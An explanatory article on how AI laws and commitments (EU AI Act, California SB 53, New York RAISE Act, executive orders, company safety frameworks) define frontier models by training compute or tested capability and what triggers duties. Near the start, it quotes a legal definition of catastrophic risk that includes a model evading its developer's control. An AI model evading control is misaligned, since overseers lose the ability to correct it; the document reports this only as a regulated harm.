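# How AI safety laws and commitments define "frontier" models and "deployment"

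## What rules for frontier AI must define

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those that power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023 governments have written laws and executive orders for these models, and their developers have signed voluntary commitments. Most of these texts concern rare but severe harms. California's SB 53, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is typical. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human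 oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

Rules for frontier AI must define which models or developers count as frontier, since a spam filter does not need a weapons-risk assessment. They must also define the event that triggers a duty, usually called "deployment". "Frontier" and "deployment" have everyday meanings, but a company's lawyers could not apply either word without a more exact test.

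### Training, weights and compute

An AI model of this type is a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, computers run the model on huge quantities of text, images or other data, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, the weights hold everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

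Developers train a model in stages. A first long run on broad data produces a general model. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on smaller and more selective data, and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The process often continues after release. A developer may build a new version on top of an old one, and if the weights are public, an unrelated company can do the same. This complicates any rule that treats "a model" as a single finished object. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that policymakers may want different obligations for the original developer and for a downstream company that modifies the model.

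Several of the laws start from the term "foundation model". SB 53 defines it as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The same foundation model can draft a contract, debug a program and translate a letter. The European Union's near-equivalent is "general-purpose AI model". Frontier models are a subset of foundation models, and Bommasani and colleagues describe them as the most capable ones. Each legal text uses its own test instead of that description.

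The most common test uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step such as multiplying two numbers. The two best-known thresholds are 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in American law. A chip that performed a quadrillion operations every second would need more than 3,000 years to reach the American figure, so developers spread a training run over many thousands of chips. The training total excludes the compute used for inference, which is running the finished model to answer questions.

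### From internal use to downloadable weights

A developer's own staff are normally the first to use a new model. They may have it write code, generate training data for other models or help with research, and this can go on for some time before anyone outside the company has access. The developer may then give access to testers, such as a government institute or a contracted laboratory, who look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Often, selected customers or partners get a preview next. They report problems but may also use the model for real work.

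For general release, a developer can put the model in a public app or offer an API, an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model and receives its answers. In both cases the weights stay on machines that the developer controls, so it can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the weights, people can download, run and modify the model on their own hardware, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the range with four older models: Google kept Gopher fully closed, OpenAI offered GPT-4 through an API, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.3, and the research group EleutherAI made Pythia fully open.

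Not every model passes through all of these stages, or in this order. Some never leave the company, while others are available for public download the day they are announced. A developer can also take a model from internal use to a public app without changing the weights or moving them to another computer, simply by giving more people permission to use them. A legislature therefore cannot define deployment by a technical event and must choose which expansion of access counts.

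### The duties at stake

Four duties recur across the texts, with variations.

- A **safety framework** is a document in which a developer explains how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks across its models, and by which it then has to abide.
- A **transparency report** is a public document about one model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions and, for larger developers, the results of risk assessments.
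- A **notice to a regulator** gives an authority information it could not easily obtain otherwise, for example that a model has crossed the EU's threshold, or what a company has concluded about the risks of using its own model internally.
- An **incident report** informs an authority after something has gone badly wrong, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone.

Requirements differ by state. California allows 15 days for an ordinary incident report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares state laws with an earlier federal draft. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028.

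These duties begin at different times, even within a single statute. In California, the duty to have a safety framework depends on a company's status as a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The company must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Incident reports are due only after an incident, but the model need not have been deployed. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use, so a model that no customer has used can still require a report.

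### Two questions in one case

Suppose a startup with $80 million in yearly revenue trains a language model using 2 × 10^26 operations. In March its engineers start using the model to write code. In April an outside laboratory tests the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In June the company opens the model to paying customers.

The company is in scope under SB 53. It became a frontier developer when it began the training run, because it intended to use more than 10^26 operations, though its revenue is too low to make it a large one. Its status stays the same all year, but whether the triggering event has happened depends on the date. In March no third party has the model. In April one does, but California does not count access given mainly for evaluation. The company does not have to publish a transparency report until June.

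Suppose the startup had used 5 × 10^25 operations instead. It would not have to report in California in June, however many customers signed up, because the model would fall outside the state's definition. If the company offered the model in the EU, it would still be presumed to belong in the top tier there, because the EU's threshold is lower.

### The main texts

The table lists the texts in order of date, with their status in December 2026.

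| Text | Date and status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023; voluntary | Companies that signed, seven at first |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023; revoked January 2025 | Federal agencies, and developers of the largest models, who had to report to the government |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024; voluntary | Companies that signed, sixteen at first |
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for systemic-risk models |
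| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; amended March 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2026; in force | Federal agencies; developers take part voluntarily |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with many duties from 2028 | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
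| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026; not enacted | Would bind frontier developers, in three tiers by revenue and AI spending |

The three state laws are closely related. California's came first, and the Illinois bill copied its definitions of foundation model, frontier model and large frontier developer almost word for word. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that the bill would place broad obligations on "large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she had negotiated with the legislature brought the act into line with California's. They repealed the first version and replaced it with a new article, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows, so descriptions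 of the RAISE Act from 2025 mostly concern a text that will never take effect.

No comparable federal statute exists yet. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", a status that the director of the National Security Agency assigns. Developers can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly does not authorize a licensing requirement.

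The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defines "deploy" much as California does but would go further. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas it occupies, and names all three state laws as targets of that clause. The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees in July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

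### Why any threshold is imperfect

The fullest official discussion of where to draw these lines is a California report by Bommasani and colleagues. It came out of a study of how the state should approach AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom asked three scholars to lead when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor to SB 53, in September 2024. The legislature cited the report in SB 53 a few months after it was published.

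A threshold is a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and subjects whoever exceeds it to more scrutiny. Other fields of law often use thresholds. The Federal Reserve, for instance, supervises American banks more closely if they have at least $250 billion in assets. But most risks vary continuously, while a threshold sorts cases into only two groups. A model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations is hardly safer than one trained with slightly more, yet California requires only the second model's developer to publish a report.

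Bommasani and colleagues add that a threshold is also a proxy. Lawmakers have to pick something they can count, even where nobody can fully measure the danger that worries them. Three practical considerations affect the choice:

- **When the answer becomes known.** A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, and can observe its effects on society only after release. It is hard to demand precautions during training from a company that learns it is covered a year later.
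- **How easily people can agree on the measurement.** Without a settled method, companies and regulators may argue over the number instead of carrying out the duty.
- **Whether outsiders can check it.** Earlier AI policy in New York serves as the warning here: where companies alone decide whether a rule applies to them, the rule may have little effect.

From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, taking into account how early and how simply a developer can determine whether they cover it and whether others can verify this. Only the legislature can adopt an update, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out. Bommasani and colleagues had urged that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as adjust the threshold.

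Existing texts define the frontier mainly by training compute, tested capability, comparison with the best models of the time, or the size of the developer. The California report has no separate category for comparison with other models, but it adds a model's impact, such as its number of commercial users, which regulators may also consider under the EU AI Act. The report recommends starting with the purpose of the rule. For example, an exemption meant to protect startups might use revenue or headcount, while a rule against misuse of dangerous abilities might use test results. A rule can also combine methods. SB 53 uses compute to identify the model and revenue to identify the developers with the heaviest duties.

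## Defining frontier by training compute

Defenders of compute thresholds think training compute is the best sign of a risky model that a regulator can get early and cheaply, though they do not think the computation is dangerous in itself.

### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. Models trained with more compute tend to have a lower loss, which measures how far a model's predictions are from the right answers. Researchers call this relationship a scaling law. Models with a lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, and more capable models can do more harm, because people can misuse them for more dangerous purposes and more people come to rely on them. These correlations are all loose, and Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, but they argue that the better proxies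 are much harder to use.

One advantage of using training compute, which the California report also stressed, is that developers know the figure early because they have to reserve and budget for tens of thousands of chips. A regulator can therefore ask for strong security against theft of the weights while training is still under way.

Compute is also hard to manipulate. To stay below a test-score limit, a developer might be able to lower a model's score without making the model much less useful. To stay below a compute limit, it has to train with less compute, which produces a weaker model if its methods stay the same. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms gradually reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but they regard this as ordinary progress rather than evasion. The distinction matters little to a regulator, because the model falls below the limit in both cases.

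Outsiders can in principle check a model's training compute, because a cloud company that rents out chips can see how heavily a customer used them without seeing the training data or the model's design. But governments have not built such checks into the rules, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the rules depend on figures developers report themselves.

Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. They assumed an optimistic price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, then a leading AI chip, and left out staff and earlier experiments. A university laboratory that has never had $7 million for a single training run can tell that it is below both thresholds without calculating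 its compute. This protection weakens over time because the compute a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years.

Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would have to notify the government and examine the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. The EU already regulates large websites this way, requiring platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they pose. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on testing. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody is then required to examine it. SB 53 broadly follows this two-step design. Its compute threshold determines which developers are covered, and the largest of them must then set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks.

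### How to calculate it

The state laws set a threshold in operations but give no method for counting them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two approaches.

The first works from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (also called weights), and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

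This approximation suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models are "sparse" and use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so engineers normally count only the active parameters in the formula.

The second approach works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve. Utilisation is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

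Consider an invented dense model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. The first formula gives:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose the developer used 16,000 H100 chips for 70 days, or about 6.05 million seconds. The Commission puts the H100's peak speed at 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the second formula gives:

16,000 × (6.05 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

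The two results differ by about 6%, which is acceptable to the Commission because it allows any method that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%, provided the developer documents its assumptions. On either figure, the model is well over the EU's threshold of 10^25 but has used less than two-fifths of the compute that would make it a frontier model in California. The run passes the EU threshold on its 19th day, but the developer would have to run the same chips for about six months to pass California's.

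A smaller model can exceed a compute threshold that a larger one does not reach if it is trained on enough data. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 operations.

Utilisation is easy to get wrong. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on the continued training of language models, applies the hardware formula to each training stage separately and reports a total of 4.6 × 10^23 operations for the larger of its two main models. Assuming 30% utilisation throughout would have understated that total by a factor of about 2.2, because one long stage ran at 85%. The difference had no legal effect, since even perfect utilisation would have given only 7.1 × 10^23, but an error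 of that size could decide whether the law applies to a model near a threshold.

### The lines in force

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The word "integer" prevents a developer from escaping the law by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the act passed by the Illinois General Assembly use the same figure and wording. In all three states the model must also be a foundation model, so a system built only to forecast the weather would fall outside the definition however much compute it used.

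The EU has two compute thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 operations, helps to identify general-purpose AI models, whose providers must document them and have a copyright policy. The European Commission chose this number, which is not in the AI Act, as an "indicative criterion" because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. The model must also be able to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. A model can meet both criteria and still not be general-purpose, for example if it was trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech. An unusually versatile model can qualify with fewer than 10^23 operations.

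Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets the higher threshold. If a general-purpose model's cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 floating-point operations, the law presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the systemic-risk tier. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the threshold for the law's "high-performance AI" category at 10^26 operations of cumulative compute. The number matches California's, but the test is narrower. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that a model must meet several criteria at once, including the use of state-of-the-art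 technology. (ZwillGen gives the compute figure as a rate per second, a common mistake. It is a total, as in the other laws.) The high threshold has drawn criticism. The IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by an association of privacy professionals, treats it as part of an effort to apply the law to as few companies as possible.

| Text | Compute line | Other conditions |
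|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26; more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None for the reporting duty |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 | Must be a foundation model |
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10^23, as an indication | Generates language, or images or video from text |
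| EU, systemic-risk model | More than 10^25, as a presumption | Must be a general-purpose model |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 | Further criteria, including state-of-the-art technology |

### Where 10^26 came from

The American threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report to the federal government their plans, their measures to protect the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The order gave no reason for the number and presented it as a stopgap until the Commerce Department defined something better. Outside estimates at the time put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10^25. By those estimates, the American threshold was aimed at the next generation of models, while the EU's was low enough to include GPT-4,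 which was already in use.

The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. These models learn from narrow data and could become useful for designing a pathogen with a small fraction of the compute that a general chatbot needs. The three state laws have no separate threshold for biology models, and they cover only foundation models designed for generality, so a specialized biology model would probably be outside them even above 10^26.

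The order also required reports about computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had a fast enough internal network, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A cluster at that limit, running at its full theoretical speed, would complete 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

California's legislature used the same threshold in SB 1047 in 2024, defining "covered models" as those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, at market prices for cloud computing. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill would have let a state agency change the compute figures from 2027. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting among other things that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized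 ones might prove just as dangerous.

The cost condition narrowed the definition. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, so a developer could have met the compute threshold without being covered by the bill. New York's first version of the RAISE Act combined the same two figures, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly joined them with "or" instead of "and", so an expensive model would count even if it had used less compute. SB 53 dropped the cost condition, and New York's amendments later did the same.

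Laws kept using the 10^26 threshold after the order ended. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois threshold to the order, and South Korea's government also referred to the American standard when it chose its own. Because legislators mostly copied a provisional figure from 2023, the agreement among these laws is weak evidence that 10^26 is the right threshold.

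### What counts toward the total

Because developers train models in stages, a law has to specify which operations to add up. SB 53 counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that the developer applies. If the developer of the invented model, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, uses another 7 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.08 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model in California. Cooley warns developers that this could also happen under New York's law, which counts operations the same way.

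Heim and Koessler argued against counting these later stages. Scaling laws describe the effect of pre-training, the first large run, and there was no comparable evidence for a combined total. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute of pre-training, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Developers would also have to recalculate the total for every new version. The argument about size is weaker now because developers have, since late 2024, made heavy use of reinforcement learning to make models reason through difficult problems. If California counted only pre-training, the invented model would stay below the line no matter how much compute its developer used to improve it. Heim and Koessler themselves cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

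The EU's count is wider and more detailed than California's. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission asks providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to make synthetic data (training material that a model generates). If a provider has a model write 100 sample answers and trains on the best 10, it must count the operations that produced all 100. It must also count the compute used to train any existing weights that it merges into the new model or uses as a starting point. For the lower 10^23 threshold, providers count only the operations that directly update the model's parameters.

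The Commission does not count compute that only helps people learn something, such as compute for safety tests and failed experiments. It also excludes compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other text on the internet. It counts operations equally whatever their numerical precision, so a developer cannot lower its total by using lower-precision arithmetic, which many chips perform faster.

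In distillation, a developer trains a new model, often a smaller one, to imitate a stronger "parent" model. The provider does not have to count the compute used to train the parent, and this exclusion could matter a great deal. The provider would still have to count the compute the parent used to generate private training data, but this may be a small part of what made the new model capable. New York's original act addressed this by covering any model distilled from a frontier model, regardless of how much compute its own training used. The legislature removed that clause in the 2026 amendments, as Cooley notes.

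SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, merged weights or distillation. A developer close to the threshold of 10^26 operations has to decide for itself whether generating training data counts toward the "computing power" used to train a model, and two careful companies could reach different answers.

### Modifying another company's model

If the original developer keeps training a model, the EU treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the original total. Under the European Commission's test, an unrelated company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model, and responsible for it, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Below that level, the company does not normally become a provider.

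A third of the invented model's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company that spent more than this on modifying the model would become the provider of a systemic-risk model and would have to notify the Commission. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a systemic-risk model. In this example, that is about a quarter of the true limit, so a company can benefit from finding out how much compute the original developer used.

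The European Commission made the limit relative because changing a large model takes more compute than making the same change to a small one. It acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would reach the limit. When one does and the model is not in the systemic-risk tier, the new provider has to document only the changes and the new training data. In its general FAQ on the guidelines, the Commission presents this as a way to let companies build on existing models without excessive burdens.

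California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, treats a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the 10^26 test. A business that fine-tunes another company's frontier model for a few thousand dollars therefore does not qualify.

The same wording appears to leave a gap. Suppose one company publishes the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the modified model seems to meet the definition of a frontier model. But the first company's model was below the 10^26 threshold, and the second company used far too little compute of its own to reach it. On the most natural reading, neither company is a frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a transparency report. In the EU, the original model would already be above the 10^25 threshold,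 and the first company would keep its duties as provider because the second added less than a third of the original compute.

A clause in an amendment before the Illinois General Assembly would have made an unaffiliated company that modifies a frontier model a frontier developer if it met the definition with respect to its own version. The original developer would not have been responsible for that version. The enacted law does not contain this clause.

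### The two-week notice

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers usually learn this before the model meets the threshold. Because companies allocate chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. The developer of the invented model could make that estimate with the first formula as soon as it had settled on 300 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. Its two weeks would start then, so the notice could be due before training began.

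The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 3.6 × 10^25, and describe how the provider estimated it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider does not have to notify yet but must keep tracking the total, including after release. A provider that plans a run of 9 × 10^24 operations and later adds a long period of reinforcement learning may cross the threshold and have to notify partway through the model's lifecycle.

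Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules for general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also place a model in the systemic-risk tier if the provider failed to report it. SB 53 has no equivalent reporting requirement, so a frontier developer does not have to tell the state that a large training run is under way.

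### Why only the EU's line can be contested

The 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds have different legal roles. The EU AI Act's systemic-risk tier covers models with high-impact capabilities, defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act treats training compute as evidence of these capabilities. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them, but the provider can try to show that its model does not.

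The provider can send its arguments with the notice. It might submit test results, or forecasts if the model does not exist yet, along with details of the design and training data. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the European Commission will consider whether the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question and how far the model is above the threshold. The developer of the invented model, at nearly four times the threshold, would need to show that the model is clearly weaker than the leading ones. Promising good safeguards would not help, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks and needs continued attention.

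The provider's duties continue after it files these arguments and end only if the Commission accepts them. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and this is not a presumption that can be rebutted. A developer can dispute the calculation or argue that its model is too specialized to be a foundation model, but it cannot exempt the model by proving that it is weak and harmless. Nor can the state bring in a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations by showing that it is dangerous. This makes the test easier to apply, since neither side has to argue about capabilities to establish whether the law covers a model. It also means that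 any mismatch between compute and danger remains until the legislature changes the definition.

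## Defining frontier by tested capability

Compute measures the resources used to train a model, not the capabilities that the law is meant to address. Under a capability-based definition, testers give the model dangerous tasks, and whether extra duties apply depends on the results.

### The case for testing

The harms covered by California's SB 53 all come from things a model might do or help someone do, and training compute is only indirect evidence of those abilities. Suppose two developers each train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, one mainly for translation and customer service and the other with months of reinforcement learning on hacking exercises. The EU presumes that both models belong in its top tier, and California leaves both out. A good hacking test would distinguish them, because the second model would give an attacker far more help.

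Tests also handle technical change better than compute thresholds do. If a new training method lets a developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the operations, the model may drop below a compute threshold, but its test score stays the same. A developer whose expensive model turns out to be weak also avoids duties meant for dangerous models. Test results also help identify which safeguards a model needs. A model that can break into networks needs different safeguards from one that can help design a virus, and a regulator can't tell which of them a developer has built just from knowing that training took 10^26 operations.

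Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this, which is why Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute only as a first filter. The dispute is mostly about whether anyone can turn "dangerously capable" into a test that is early, reliable and open enough to base legal duties on.

### How company thresholds work

AI companies have the most practice at classifying models by tested capability. A capability threshold in a company's safety framework describes a dangerous ability and commits the company to certain safeguards once a model has it. The threshold determines how the company treats its own model, not whether a law covers it. But SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish such thresholds and follow their frameworks, which gives the thresholds some legal force. The state lets each company choose its own thresholds, so they can differ between competitors.

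The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of threshold for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself. The levels for cyberattack are roughly as follows:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | Have sufficient safeguards in place before deployment |
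| Critical | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a broad goal | Have sufficient safeguards during development as well |

Developers must turn phrases in these descriptions, such as "reasonably well-defended", into tests they can run. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, describes three kinds: hacking puzzles with a hidden piece of text to recover, web applications with known flaws to exploit, and simulated networks to attack from start to finish. OpenAI treats strong results on all three as necessary but not sufficient for the High level, because a simulated network may lack the defenders and messiness of a real one. An internal safety group then reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to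 the company's leaders, who decide.

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate a cyberattack from end to end, but it could not rule this out, so it treated the model as High. This was the first time it had done so for cyberattack. It released the model with extra monitoring for malicious requests and set up a program through which security professionals could verify their identity and get fuller access. The test scores informed the High classification but did not settle it, since another company could have read the same scores correctly and reached the opposite conclusion.

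Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below each one. The threshold is meant to be low enough that a model will trigger the alert before a successor can reach the critical level unnoticed. In the February 2025 version, one cyber level was the ability to cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for that level in 2025 but, in Google's judgment, did not reach the level itself. Google responded by testing more often and bringing forward its work on safeguards.

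Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties safeguards to thresholds, but its versions up to 2025 had no formal threshold for cyberattack, although the company tested for that ability. In its best-known decision under the policy, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A new version in February 2026 kept capability thresholds but dropped the company's commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind, which shows that a company can change the consequences of crossing a voluntary threshold by revising its policy.

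### The EU's capability test

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model can enter the systemic-risk tier in two ways. It can have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least on a par with those of the most advanced models, as evaluated with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Alternatively, the Commission can use the criteria in Annex XIII to decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

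Read literally, the first route covers any highly capable model whatever its compute, and the threshold of 10^25 operations is only an easier way to show that a model is highly capable. The European Commission applies the route more narrowly. In its answers to companies' questions, it does not expect the provider of a model below the threshold to notify it or follow the safety rules unless it has designated the model.

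The criteria for such a decision include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the compute, and the types of input and output, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Annex XIII also lists benchmark results, the model's autonomy, its access to tools, and its reach. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. The Commission has singled out autonomy and tool use as potentially decisive for models that power AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. No criterion has a fixed weight, so a regulator can weigh dangerous abilities against popularity and size.

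Suppose a company trains a very efficient model with 8 × 10^24 operations, and it performs as well as the leading models. The company has no duty to notify the Commission. The Commission might still designate the model, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The company would then take on the duties of the systemic-risk tier. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, it can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the company must wait another six months before asking again.

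The Commission does not appear to have used this power. The Act requires it to publish and maintain a current list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade-secret protection, but its page on Article 52 has no list. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a press release of July 30, 2026, names no designated model either. The release mentions that the Scientific Panel had only recently held its first meeting, so expert alerts are very unlikely to have played a part before the summer.

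Designating models has also been a low priority for the Commission. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported in February that the criteria for designation had moved down the Commission's list of work for the year, according to an internal document. A year earlier, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) called the Commission under-resourced. The difficulty is partly scientific. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's in-house research service, had to assemble outside experts to develop methods for deciding when a model might pose systemic risks.

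The Commission is now gaining the means to test models. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces rules, in force since August 10, 2026, on how providers must give the Commission technical access to their models and how the Commission selects independent experts to evaluate them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The office evidently has a working view of which companies are in the systemic-risk tier, even though there is no public list.

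### Executive Order 14409

The United States went further toward a pure capability test and made the test secret. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. He had postponed a ceremony planned for May 21 because of concerns that an earlier draft would hurt American competitiveness. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the main change was to shorten the government review period from 90 days to 30.

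Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no compute figure. The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials, but the wording leaves some doubt whether "determination" means setting the threshold, deciding that a particular model meets it, or both. Most accounts assume that the director does both.

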